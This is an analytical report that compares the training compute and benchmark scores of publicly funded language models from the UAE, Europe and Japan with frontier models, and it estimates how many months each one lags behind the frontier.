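The estimate of GPT-4's compute is the weak point in this calculation. If OpenAI used twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, Falcon-180B's ratio would be just above 10 and it would fail. Almazrouei and colleagues put GPT-4's pretraining compute at four to five times Falcon-180B's, but they relied on leaked details summarised by SemiAnalysis, so their figure is not strong independent support.

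### The developers' comparisons

TII released Falcon-180B on 6 September 2023, according to ATRC. Almazrouei and colleagues later called it one of the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and PaLM 2 Large, the largest version of the model Google had announced that May.

Their main evidence is a comparison with PaLM 2 Large on a set of language tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. Falcon-180B averaged 77.1% and PaLM 2 Large 77.5%. They were close on most tasks, but Falcon-180B was clearly worse at reading comprehension and at judging whether one statement follows from another. On one version of the latter task, it scored 60.5% and PaLM 2 Large 73.1%.

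Falcon compared less favourably with OpenAI's models. The table gives the scores in per cent. Winogrande, like HellaSwag, tests common sense, and ARC Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85.5 | 95.3 | 89.0 |
| Winogrande | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.2 | 96.3 | 87.8 |
| MMLU | 70.0 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| HumanEval | 48.1 | 67.0 | 35.4 |

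Falcon-180B almost matched GPT-4 on Winogrande. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, it was 16 points behind GPT-4 and level with GPT-3.5. On programming it was well behind both. The claim that it was among the top three models therefore holds, at best, for some language tests and not for programming. The developers published no comparison with Anthropic's Claude models.

These scores depended heavily on the testing protocol. On ARC Challenge, Falcon-180B scored 63.7% when the prompt left out the possible answers and 83.5% when it listed them. Neither prompt included worked examples. Almazrouei and colleagues tried to match the protocol behind each rival's published score, but note that most papers don't report their prompts. So differences of a few points between Falcon-180B and its rivals are weak evidence of which model is better.

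There is less independent evidence. Hugging Face tests open models itself and ranks them on a leaderboard, which Falcon-40B topped in May 2023, according to TII. But the leaderboard compares open models only with one another. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) describes Falcon-180B's results as comparable to those of PaLM 2 Large, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it repeats the developers' comparisons and overstates the one with GPT-4.

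### How far behind Falcon-180B was

GPT-4 is the first frontier model in this comparison to score at least as high as Falcon-180B on HellaSwag, Winogrande, ARC Challenge and MMLU. It came out in March 2023, so the equal-score lag is just under six months.

Six months is a minimum, because few frontier models have comparable scores from 2022. On MMLU, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored 0.6 points less than Falcon-180B and was available in November 2022. PaLM scored 69.3%, 1.3 points less than Falcon-180B, in April 2022. If differences this small count as ties, Falcon-180B's lag on MMLU is nine months against GPT-3.5 and 17 months against PaLM.

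The lag is longer in programming, without any such allowance. PaLM-Coder, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on code, solved 35.9% of HumanEval problems in April 2022. Falcon-180B solved 35.4% about 17 months later.

Almazrouei and colleagues attributed the weakness in programming to the training text, only 3% of which was code, or about 115 billion tokens. After training had begun, the team found that it could have collected about a trillion. They recommended training future models on much more code, and suggested that the small share of technical writing had also lowered the MMLU score.

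Falcon-180B lags by less than 12 months on four of the five tests in the table, so it passes the mark for test scores as well as the one for compute. The test-score result is provisional, because a fuller record of 2022 models could lengthen the lags.

The gap was probably wider for people who wanted an assistant. TII concentrated on pretraining and tuned the chat version only lightly, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Almazrouei and colleagues advised users to add safeguards before deploying the model. It could also handle only 2,048 tokens of text at a time, which is short for a long conversation or a large program.

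An experiment with Falcon-40B shows why the test scores can't settle the matter. The team made several tuned versions and asked 15 people to rate their answers to 250 prompts, without telling them which version had written each answer. The version with the best score on a standard set of language tests received the worst ratings.

### The strongest model anyone could download

Falcon-180B compared better with other open-weight models. Its main rival was Meta's Llama 2 70B, from July 2023. By the developers' figures, Falcon-180B scored higher on MMLU (70.6% to 68.9%), HellaSwag (89.0% to 87.3%) and HumanEval (35.4% to 30.5%).

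These were small gains for the compute. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Falcon-180B used about 4.5 times as much compute. Falcon-180B was also too large to run on ordinary computers. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* gives its memory requirement as at least 320 gigabytes, compared with 40 for Falcon-40B.

TII published the weights of all three models, but not everything needed to reproduce them. It released 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about an eighth of the English part, and kept its training software private. Falcon-180B's licence also restricted some uses, while the smaller models had a standard open-source licence. Falcon was therefore open-weight, but less open than BLOOM.

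In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues still listed Falcon-180B as the downloadable model with the most training compute. Three months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which used ten times as much.

### Smaller models after 2023

TII seemed to have the money to continue. In February 2024 it launched the Falcon Foundation, a nonprofit for open-source AI, with a $300 million contribution, according to Wamda's *UAE launches $300 million Falcon Foundation to develop open-source AI* (2024). But TII does not appear to have pretrained another language model as large as Falcon-180B.

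Falcon 2, from May 2024, had 11 billion parameters. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) also describes a version that accepts images. Falcon 3, from December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters. The table compares the operation count of each main pretraining run with that of the largest known run at the time. The 2024 ratios are minimums, because the size of that year's largest run is uncertain.

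| Model | Released | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 83 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.5 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | about 5 | 3.3 × 10^23 | at least 60 |
| Falcon 3 7B | December 2024 | about 14 | 5.9 × 10^23 | at least 64 |

TII's later models were smaller and trained for longer, following advice that Almazrouei and colleagues gave in 2023. They wrote that running a model can cost more than training it once many people use it, and that outsiders can adapt small models more easily. They recommended training on at least 4 to 5 trillion tokens, and on 10 to 15 trillion for larger models.

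Falcon-H1, from May 2025, had versions with up to 34 billion parameters. The smallest had only 521 million, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). The models combined the usual attention mechanism with a state-space component, which processes long texts with less computation and which the team had avoided in 2023 as unproven.

Even the largest Falcon-H1, with 34 billion parameters, almost certainly used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run of the time, Grok-3's, which used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach a tenth, it would have had to train on about 225 trillion tokens, 45 times the English text in RefinedWeb.

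The newest releases have narrower aims. In October 2026 TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic, along with a speech-recognition model and one that reads Arabic documents. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports that Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of the dialect and its culture, and beat every open Arabic or multilingual model that TII evaluated. The report gives no scores for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so an equal-score lag can't be calculated. Arabic, which Falcon-180B had neglected, has become a central purpose of the series.

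TII's leaders describe the change as a choice. Hakim Hacid, its chief AI researcher, told the Emirati state news agency WAM that Falcon shows how developers can build advanced, efficient AI without vast computing resources (*UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities*, 2026). Faisal Al Bannai, who oversees TII as ATRC's secretary-general, told Gulf News that the country gains the freedom to set its own priorities.

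That account fits the recent models better than Falcon-180B, which needed 4,096 chips. Cost may also have played a part. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars, and a model needed 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to come within a factor of ten of Grok-3's training compute. One such run could have used a large part of the $300 million, before any spending on experiments, staff or a successor. Public statements don't show whether TII decided that small models were more useful or that the frontier had become too expensive.

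Falcon-180B met the criteria for compute and, provisionally, for test scores, but TII does not count as a near-frontier developer because it has not repeated the result.

### Jais and the K2 models

Other Emirati developers have also relied on commercial partners. Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion parameters, came out in August 2023, a week before Falcon-180B. Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, built it with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI and the American chipmaker Cerebras. They trained it on Condor Galaxy, a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42, so Jais was not trained on a public machine either. Unlike Falcon-180B, Jais was built to handle Arabic, but it was far too small to approach the frontier.

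The university also works on the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2-65B, from 2024, has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a seventh of Falcon-180B's compute and at most 1/36 of GPT-4's. K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, has 32 billion parameters. The university built it by post-training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so its scores, like Bielik's, owe much to another developer's pretraining.

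## Poro, OLMo, Teuken and EuroLLM on European machines

BLOOM's training run took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 2022. Two years later, teams using European public machines released four smaller models: OLMo 7B and Poro 34B, trained on LUMI; Teuken 7B, trained on JUWELS; and EuroLLM-9B, trained on MareNostrum 5. Each run took between about a quarter and just over half as much compute as BLOOM's. Over the same period, the largest known run grew from PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to at least the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for GPT-4.

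Most of the equal-score lags below are based on MMLU, because all four models have published scores on it. The record of frontier MMLU scores has a gap between GPT-3's 44% in May 2020 and the 67.5% of DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022. All four models scored between those two figures, so each has a range of lags, with the shortest counted from Chinchilla and the longest from GPT-3. DeepMind never made Chinchilla available to the public, and if only models that people could use are counted, GPT-3.5 replaces it and the shortest lags fall by eight months.

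### Poro 34B: Finnish on LUMI

Silo AI and the University of Turku built Poro for Finnish, which has fewer than six million native speakers. An earlier project, FinGPT, had collected about 40 billion tokens of Finnish and trained models only on that text, going through it about eight times to reach 300 billion tokens. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than its 13-billion-parameter one. In *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) interpreted this as a sign that the project had too little text.

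For Poro, the team mixed Finnish with text that is easier to find. The 1 trillion training tokens consisted of:

- 32 billion tokens of Finnish, used four times, which made up about 13% of the total
- 542 billion tokens of English, used once
- 208 billion tokens of program code, used one and a half times
- 8 billion tokens of matching English and Finnish sentences, written as translation exercises

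The team stopped at four passes through the Finnish text because earlier research had found that repeated text quickly becomes less useful after that. They used a mixture because they expected the model to learn general skills from English and code and then use them in Finnish, with paired sentences linking the two languages.

On FIN-bench, a set of tasks in Finnish, Poro averaged 66.3%, compared with 49.7% for the best FinGPT model. It had already passed FinGPT a tenth of the way through training, after roughly 13 billion tokens of Finnish.

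FIN-bench is multiple-choice and much of it is translated from English, so a good score doesn't prove that a model writes good Finnish. Luukkonen and colleagues therefore asked several models to continue 50 news headlines and 50 thesis titles, five times each, and had GPT-4 compare each text with Poro's. Meta's Llama 33B had beaten FinGPT on FIN-bench, but GPT-4 preferred its news texts to Poro's only 2% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter FinGPT won 53% of the news comparisons and Poro won 34%, with the rest tied. Luukkonen and colleagues call the two roughly equal, but on these figures the older FinGPT was somewhat ahead. The English and code seem to have helped Poro solve problems in Finnish without making its Finnish more fluent. The team didn't have the resources to train versions without the code or the matching sentences, so it doesn't know which ingredient helped most.

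Poro's best results were in translation. On 100 test sentences, it scored 37.6 from English into Finnish, compared with 37.3 for Google Translate and 35.3 for GPT-4, though GPT-4 scored 37.5 when the team ran it themselves. From Finnish into English, Poro scored 39.8 and GPT-4 scored 40.2. Poro was therefore level with the frontier on this one task, although the sentences were short and simple.

Poro was far behind the frontier on general tests. It scored 46.3% on MMLU, almost the same as Falcon-40B, which had trained on the same number of tokens, mostly English. The frontier had first reached that score between 25 and 47 months before the Poro paper appeared in April 2024.

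Poro's training compute was 6 × (3.4 × 10^10 parameters) × (10^12 tokens) ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and the largest known run used at least 98 times as much. Poro trained on 128 of LUMI's 2,978 GPU nodes, which contain 512 AMD modules that LUMI's software counts as 1,024 GPUs. At the reported speed of about 174,000 tokens per second, a trillion tokens take 66 days. If speed had grown in proportion to the number of nodes, all of LUMI's GPU nodes could have performed about 23 times as many operations in that time. That is 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than Falcon-180B used, but LUMI's other users would have had no GPUs for two months.

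In a statement on the risks of releasing Poro, Luukkonen and colleagues wrote that a model of its size and training duration "does not represent new frontier capability".

### OLMo 7B: the same model on two kinds of chip

The Allen Institute for AI built OLMo so that scientists could study a language model in full. It released the final weights, the training data, the code and more than 500 versions of the model saved during training.

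Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe the two parallel runs in *OLMo*. One used up to 256 LUMI nodes (1,024 AMD modules), and the other used 27 servers from MosaicML (216 Nvidia A100 chips). The team trained both copies on the same text in the same order, adjusting the number of tokens per training step slightly to suit each machine. By 2 trillion tokens, the two copies performed almost identically on the institute's tests.

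The two OLMo runs are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on whether training on a public machine produces a worse model, and they showed no sign that it does. With the same recipe and the same amount of text, the AMD chips at LUMI produced a model of the same quality as the Nvidia chips did. The runs don't show that the two machines were equally fast or convenient, and Groeneveld and colleagues estimate that the LUMI run used 135 megawatt-hours of electricity, against 104 for the Nvidia run. The LUMI run also relied on a private company's engineering, because the institute based OLMo's code on code written by MosaicML.

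OLMo's main checkpoint trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, nearly all English, which works out to about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. That is at most 1/190 of the largest run known in February 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI released the model.

The pretrained model scored 28.3% on MMLU, barely above guessing. The institute's instruction tuning raised the score to 47.3%, slightly above the tuned version of Llama 2 7B. The equal-score lag is therefore between 23 and 45 months. Later improvements to the data and training raised the pretrained model's score to 52%.

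The institute trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on two private clusters called Jupiter and Augusta, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). This Jupiter is unrelated to JUPITER, the German public supercomputer. The institute also trained a robotics model on its Jupiter, which *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes as a cluster of 1,024 H100s in Austin, Texas, operated by the company Cirrascale. At 40% utilisation, those chips could repeat the main OLMo 7B run in about three days.

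The institute does not appear to have explained why it left LUMI. It may have left because a private cluster offered newer chips all year without an application, but this is a guess.

It isn't clear where the institute trained OLMo 3. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports July 2026 tests of the institute's training software on Nvidia B300 chips, which LUMI does not have. Those tests and the robotics work suggest that the institute has not gone back to LUMI, but neither is direct evidence of where it trained OLMo 3.

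### Teuken 7B: three years from start to release

OpenGPT-X, a consortium led by Fraunhofer, began work at the start of 2022 and released Teuken in November 2024. It trained the model on about 4 trillion tokens in all 24 official EU languages.

The consortium built a tokenizer for those languages because standard tokenizers, built mostly from English text, split words in other languages into more pieces. The same sentence then takes more computation in Greek than in English, and less Greek text fits into the model's context window. Researchers measure this splitting by fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

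Teuken's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 250,680 pieces, compared with 32,000 for Mistral 7B. A large vocabulary keeps fertility low, but the model has to store two lists of numbers for each piece, one for reading and one for writing. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) compared several tokenizers in *EuroLLM-9B* and found that their own, with 128,000 pieces, had about the same fertility as Teuken's in most languages. Each list in EuroLLM-9B has 4,096 numbers, so the vocabulary takes up about 1 billion parameters. Teuken's vocabulary would take up about 2 billion, which is a lot for a model of 7 to 9 billion.

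The project spent part of the time before release on research, and its members published a study of tokenizer choice in 2023. According to the project's own account, *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (2025), it prepared data and ran experiments on an older part of JUWELS with V100 chips. It also tested newer Nvidia chips and JEDI, an early module of JUPITER, to see which technologies were promising.

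The delay mattered because the frontier moved so far during it. Teuken's training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. When the project began, the largest run in the comparison with BLOOM was Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-530B, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If Teuken had been finished then, its compute ratio would have been about 5, within the near-frontier limit of 10. By the time it came out, the ratio was at least 119.

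In Martins and colleagues' averages across the EU's languages, the research version of Teuken beat Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions (55% to 51%) and HellaSwag (61% to 57%), but scored only 38% on the translated MMLU, compared with Llama's 57%. Teuken seems to have learned its languages better than it learned facts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested it in English for their Apertus report and measured 49.0% on MMLU, which put it between 32 and 54 months behind the frontier.

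### EuroLLM 9B and 22B

A group of European universities and companies, including Unbabel and the University of Edinburgh, started EuroLLM to serve the EU's 24 official languages and added 11 others, among them Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. EuroLLM-9B came out on 9 December 2024, two weeks after Teuken.

The EuroLLM team trained its model on about 4 trillion tokens in three phases, using better text in the later phases. It was difficult to judge text quality in 35 languages. An English web dataset already had scores for how educational each page was, so the team translated pages from it into other languages, trained a small classifier on the translations and their scores, and used the classifier to grade web pages in the remaining languages.

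The team also tested how much English to use in the second phase by running that phase on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with 80 billion tokens instead of 400 billion, and trying three mixtures. The mixture with the least English did best on HellaSwag and MMLU across 11 EU languages but did slightly worse on school science. The team therefore cut English from 50% of the text in the first phase to 32.5% in the later ones.

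The run used 400 of MareNostrum 5's H100s, or about 9%. It took about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which those chips could perform in roughly 16 days at 40% utilisation. The frontier model of the time used at least 91 times as much training compute.

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports a larger model with 22.6 billion parameters. The paper thanks EuroHPC for three grants of computing time, two of which were also credited for the 9B model, so the team probably used MareNostrum 5 again. The model would count as publicly trained on any EuroHPC machine. It was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, like the 9B model, so training compute rose only with model size, to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, two and a half times that of the 9B model. But the largest known run had grown about 25-fold since GPT-4, to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the ratio of the largest run's compute to EuroLLM's rose to about 920.

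In the Apertus report's tests, EuroLLM-9B scored 58.4% on MMLU, which puts it 33 to 55 months behind the frontier. The lag in programming is similar. The December 2024 version solved 35.4% of HumanEval problems, and Google's PaLM-Coder had solved 35.9% in April 2022, 32 months earlier.

The final 22B model scored 69.8% on MMLU in the developers' tests. GPT-3.5 had reached 70.0% by November 2022, so the lag is at least 38 months even if the 22B model came out at the start of 2026. The 22B model solved 53.9% of HumanEval problems, a score GPT-4 had surpassed in March 2023. It got 26.8% on GPQA Diamond, about what guessing would give.

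Post-training accounts for a good part of the 22B model's scores. The preview and final versions started from similar pretrained models, but new post-training data raised the MMLU score from 65.3% to 69.8% and HumanEval from 43.1% to 53.9%. The data contained 10.6 million examples. The team used open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and others to write many of the answers, and another model to pick the best ones. EuroLLM's compute figures don't include the compute those companies used for their models.

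### What "best for its size" means

Martins and colleagues wrote that EuroLLM-9B was, at release, the most capable open European-made language model "of its size". That claim excludes larger, closed and non-European models. The comparison of pretrained models included only three other European ones, Mistral 7B, Occiglot and Salamandra, and EuroLLM-9B ranked first of the four on all six tests.

The comparison with models from elsewhere was closer. The team called EuroLLM-9B comparable to Google's Gemma 2 9B. That is fair for school science and HellaSwag, where the two pretrained models' scores differed by at most about a point and a half, but on MMLU, averaged across the EU's languages, Gemma scored 66.2% and EuroLLM 55.7%. In translation, EuroLLM's tuned version beat every other model in the comparison, including Gemma, by more than three points.

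The team described the 22B model's results as competitive with those of models of comparable size. The closest match, Mistral 3.2, another European model with 24 billion parameters, scored higher on nine of the ten English tests, including 77.3% to 69.8% on MMLU and 73.6% to 53.9% on HumanEval. Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 14B scored higher on all ten. The team ran every model without extended reasoning, so Qwen could probably have done better still.

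EuroLLM-22B was the strongest of the fully open European models in most of these tests, but the team acknowledged that its models still trail the best open-weight ones. As with Poro, translation was the exception. EuroLLM-22B scored 83.9 on a test covering the EU's languages, compared with 84.0 for the best open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B.

Comparing models of equal size is a fair way to judge a training recipe and helps people choose a model to run on a single graphics card. But the frontier has no size limit, so a model can rank first among those with 7 to 9 billion parameters and still be years behind the frontier.

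The Apertus report lists post-training MMLU scores of 49.0% for Teuken, 58.4% for EuroLLM-9B, 65.3% for the EuroLLM-22B preview and 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024, so a small model that beat both Teuken and EuroLLM-9B was already available to download when they came out. Llama 3.1 8B was well behind the frontier, since GPT-4 had scored 86% about 16 months earlier. A European model that matched the best of its size would therefore still have been more than a year behind the frontier.

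These models ranked in the same order in the EuroLLM team's own tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.3%, the 22B preview again scored 65.3% and the original 9B model scored 57.5%, although the team used language models to judge the answers. The ranking is fairly reliable because two independent groups reached it. Poro's 46.3% and OLMo's 47.3% come from other protocols, so they can't be added to the ranking.

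One weakness of the ranking as a measure of the European teams is that the test was in English, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on much more English text. When Martins and colleagues averaged MMLU scores across the EU's languages, Llama led EuroLLM-9B by less than 2 points, compared with 14 in the Apertus report.

The other weakness is that models with equal parameter counts can differ widely in training compute. If Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens, the reported figure for Llama 3 70B, the run took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times EuroLLM-9B's compute and a third more than EuroLLM-22B's. So the European models lost to a model of similar or smaller size that had probably received more training. The EuroLLM team made the same point about Apertus-70B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, and suggested that more high-quality text would help close the gap.

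None of these models comes close to the near-frontier thresholds, a compute ratio under 10 and a lag under 12 months. OLMo has the shortest lag in the table, which falls to 15 months when measured from GPT-3.5 instead of Chinchilla.

| Model | Developer | Machine | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Languages | Compute ratio | Equal-score lag on MMLU (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
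| OLMo 7B, February 2024 | Allen Institute for AI | LUMI and a private cluster | 7 | 2.46 | English | at least 190 | 23–45 |
| Poro 34B, April 2024 | Silo AI and the University of Turku | LUMI | 34 | 1 | Finnish and English, plus code | at least 98 | 25–47 |
| Teuken 7B, November 2024 | OpenGPT-X | JUWELS | 7 | 4 | 24 | at least 119 | 32–54 |
| EuroLLM-9B, December 2024 | European universities and companies | MareNostrum 5 | 9.2 | 4 | 35 | at least 91 | 33–55 |
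| EuroLLM-22B, 2026 | European universities and companies | EuroHPC, probably MareNostrum 5 | 22.6 | 4 | 35 | about 920 | at least 38 |

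## LLM-jp in Japan and earlier state-laboratory models in China

Japan's largest public project, LLM-jp, concentrated on Japanese and English, whereas the European teams trained on up to 35 languages. It began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 language researchers, hosted by the National Institute of Informatics (NII), and had more than 2,600 participants by March 2026. *LLM-jp* (2024), the project's technical report, notes that only 0.11% of GPT-3's training text was Japanese, and that relying entirely on foreign models could be an economic risk.

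LLM-jp has trained models on both public machines and commercial servers, and for each generation it chose an older OpenAI model as a baseline. The table also includes Fugaku-LLM, a separate Japanese project. The compute figures come from the operation count.

| Model | Released | Machine | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio | Closed baseline and its age at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
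| LLM-jp-13B v1.0 | October 2023 | mdx (public) | 0.3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | about 860 | text-davinci-003, 11 months |
| LLM-jp-13B v2.0 | April 2024 | mdx (public) | 0.26 | 2.0 × 10^22 | at least 1,000 | text-davinci-003, 17 months |
| Fugaku-LLM 13B | May 2024 | Fugaku (public) | 0.38 | 3.0 × 10^22 | at least 670 | none |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | December 2024 | Google Cloud and SAKURA Internet (commercial) | 2.1 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 17 to 46 | GPT-3.5, 25 months |
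| LLM-jp-4 8B | April 2026 | ABCI 3.0 (public) | 11.7 | 6.0 × 10^23 | about 830 | GPT-4o, 23 months |
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | April 2026 | ABCI 3.0 (public) | 11.7 | 2.7 × 10^23 | about 1,900 | GPT-4o, 23 months |

### The 13-billion-parameter models

When LLM-jp started, nobody in its model-building group had solid experience pretraining a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten servers. The group chose the academic platform mdx because it had just opened and had available GPUs. The engineers set up 128 A100s, but a fault in the network switches caused data loss between servers. They couldn't fix it before the start date, so they trained on 96. The run took 26 days, about five more than it would have without stoppages and manual restarts.

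The team tested the models in Japanese by having GPT-4 compare their answers to 80 open-ended questions with answers from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released in November 2022. The best version of v1.0 won 28% of the comparisons. Version 1.1, released in February 2024 with the same pretraining but better instruction data, won 61%. The best version of v2.0 won 72%.

LLM-jp v2.0 scored higher than text-davinci-003 in Japanese, so it came out less than 17 months after the first model to do as well. If that model was GPT-4, the lag was 13 months.

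This estimate is generous because it rests on 80 questions and a single judge, and another Japanese test, the project's own llm-jp-eval, ranked the models differently. That test consists mostly of conventional language tasks with short answers. The version of v1.0 that scored highest on it, with 0.536 out of 1, won only 7% of the comparisons with text-davinci-003. The team had tuned that version on training examples from some of the same tasks, which probably taught it to give brief answers. A version of v1.1 tuned without those examples scored only 0.365 on llm-jp-eval but won 60% of the comparisons.

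In English, the lag was much longer. The v1.0 models scored between 26% and 31% on MMLU, little better than guessing. Llama 2 7B, with about half as many parameters, scored 47%. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, scored 44%, so the lag was at least 41 months.

The v2.0 model scored 25% on a mixture of MMLU and a Japanese counterpart, so it probably hadn't caught up with GPT-3 either, which would put its English lag at 47 months or more. Comparing this with its estimated 13-month lag in Japanese overstates its advantage in Japanese, because the Japanese estimate is based on conversation and the English one on exam questions.

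### 172 billion parameters on commercial servers

LLM-jp first tried to train a model of GPT-3's size on the public machine ABCI, but ran into sudden jumps in prediction error. It then won support from GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry.

According to NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*, the team processed the first 0.4 trillion tokens of the main training run on Google Cloud, with GENIAC's support. It processed the rest, up to 2.1 trillion, on servers from the Japanese cloud company SAKURA Internet, with a grant from the education ministry. All of these machines were commercial, so the model was state-funded but not trained on a public supercomputer.

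The model used more than half as much compute as Falcon-180B. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2024, so the largest training run by then had used at least 17 times as much compute as the model, which is outside the near-frontier limit of 10. The ratio could be as high as 46, because the largest run of 2024 may have used close to 10^26 FLOP. With fivefold annual growth, these ratios mean a delay of 21 to 29 months. The model would be within the limit if compared with GPT-4, which took about nine times as much compute to train.

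NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* reports that the team's first versions of the model, trained on 0.7 and 1.4 trillion tokens, performed much worse than earlier models because of problems with the training settings. NII later released a better version, also trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the team appears to have repeated much of the run. The compute ratio leaves out the failed attempt, which used up to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-thirds as much as the final run.

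The finished model scored 0.613 on llm-jp-eval, compared with 0.590 for GPT-3.5, and 0.669 on the test suite that GENIAC uses, compared with 0.653. NII does not name the version of GPT-3.5. The lag in Japanese was 25 months if these narrow wins count as ties, or 21 months if GPT-4 was the first to reach the finished model's scores. Both figures are close to the delay in compute. The lag in English can't be estimated because NII's announcement gives no MMLU score or other English result.

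The model's performance in Japanese was also uneven. According to LLM-jp's model description, it averaged 7.57 out of 10 on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers graded by GPT-4. It scored 9.56 on the humanities but 4.85 on programming and 3.75 on mathematics.

Preferred Networks, a private Japanese company that also took part in GENIAC, reports a better result for its PLaMo-100B, which it says beat GPT-4 on Jaster, a Japanese benchmark, and on Rakuda, a test of knowledge specific to Japan. But when LLM-jp trained its own model on examples it also calls Jaster, the model's llm-jp-eval scores rose without the model getting better at conversation. The Jaster result is therefore weak evidence that PLaMo-100B had caught up with GPT-4 in general ability.

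### LLM-jp-4 on ABCI

NII returned to a public machine, ABCI 3.0 (the current version of ABCI), to train its two newest models. It released them on 3 April 2026, according to JST's *NII develops new domestic LL trained on a high-quality corpus* (2026). One is a dense model with 8.6 billion parameters. The other, 32B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token.

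The larger of the two training runs took 30 times as much compute as the v2.0 run two years earlier. At fivefold growth a year, the largest frontier runs would have grown 25-fold over the same period. On those figures, LLM-jp's public runs grew about as fast as the frontier runs but remained about 800 to 1,000 times smaller. The 2026 comparison uses Grok 4, so it probably understates the gap.

NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs, "LLM-jp-4 8B" and "LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B"* claims performance above that of GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 assigned the scores, which are out of ten.

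| Test | LLM-jp-4 8B | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese MT-Bench | 7.54 | 7.82 | 7.29 | 7.33 | 7.14 |
| English MT-Bench | 7.79 | 7.86 | 7.69 | 7.85 | 7.69 |

LLM-jp-4 came out almost 23 months after GPT-4o, so the lag is under 23 months in both languages. The comparison can't narrow this further because it includes no closed frontier model newer than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 marked the answers, but NII does not list a score for it.

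The English test also seems too easy to separate the models. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, tied with GPT-4o, and all five scores are within 0.2 points of each other. The lead over GPT-4o on the Japanese test is larger, at 0.25 to 0.53 points, but it comes from a short test with one judge.

On a broader set of 42 Japanese and English datasets, NII found both LLM-jp-4 models comparable to GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B in Japanese. Anyone could already download those two models, so LLM-jp-4 probably gave users little new ability apart from better Japanese conversation.

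NII plans a larger model, LLM-jp-4 332B-A31B, by March 2027. If it has 31 billion active parameters, as its name suggests, and is trained on the same 11.7 trillion tokens, training it will take about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the 172B model of 2024. Grok 4 used about 230 times as much.

### Fugaku-LLM: training without GPUs

Fugaku, at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, ranked first on the TOP500 list of supercomputers from June 2020 to November 2021. Each of its 158,976 nodes has one general-purpose processor, the Fujitsu A64FX, and no GPUs. Researchers from Tokyo Institute of Technology, Tohoku University, RIKEN, Fujitsu and other organisations trained Fugaku-LLM on 13,824 nodes. That was 8.7% of the machine, according to The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024).

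According to *Fugaku-LLM* (Shirahata, 2025), the team originally planned to use ten million node-hours at half of peak speed. This would yield 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about five times what the team thought it could get from a day on ABCI's 4,352 GPUs. In early tests, however, training ran at only 10% of peak.

Engineers had to adapt the AI software to Fujitsu's processor, and the nodes spent about 90% of their time exchanging results or waiting for one another. The engineers made matrix multiplication six times as fast and communication three times as fast, partly by assigning neighbouring pieces of the work to physically neighbouring nodes. This raised efficiency to about 20% in tests with a 30-billion-parameter model.

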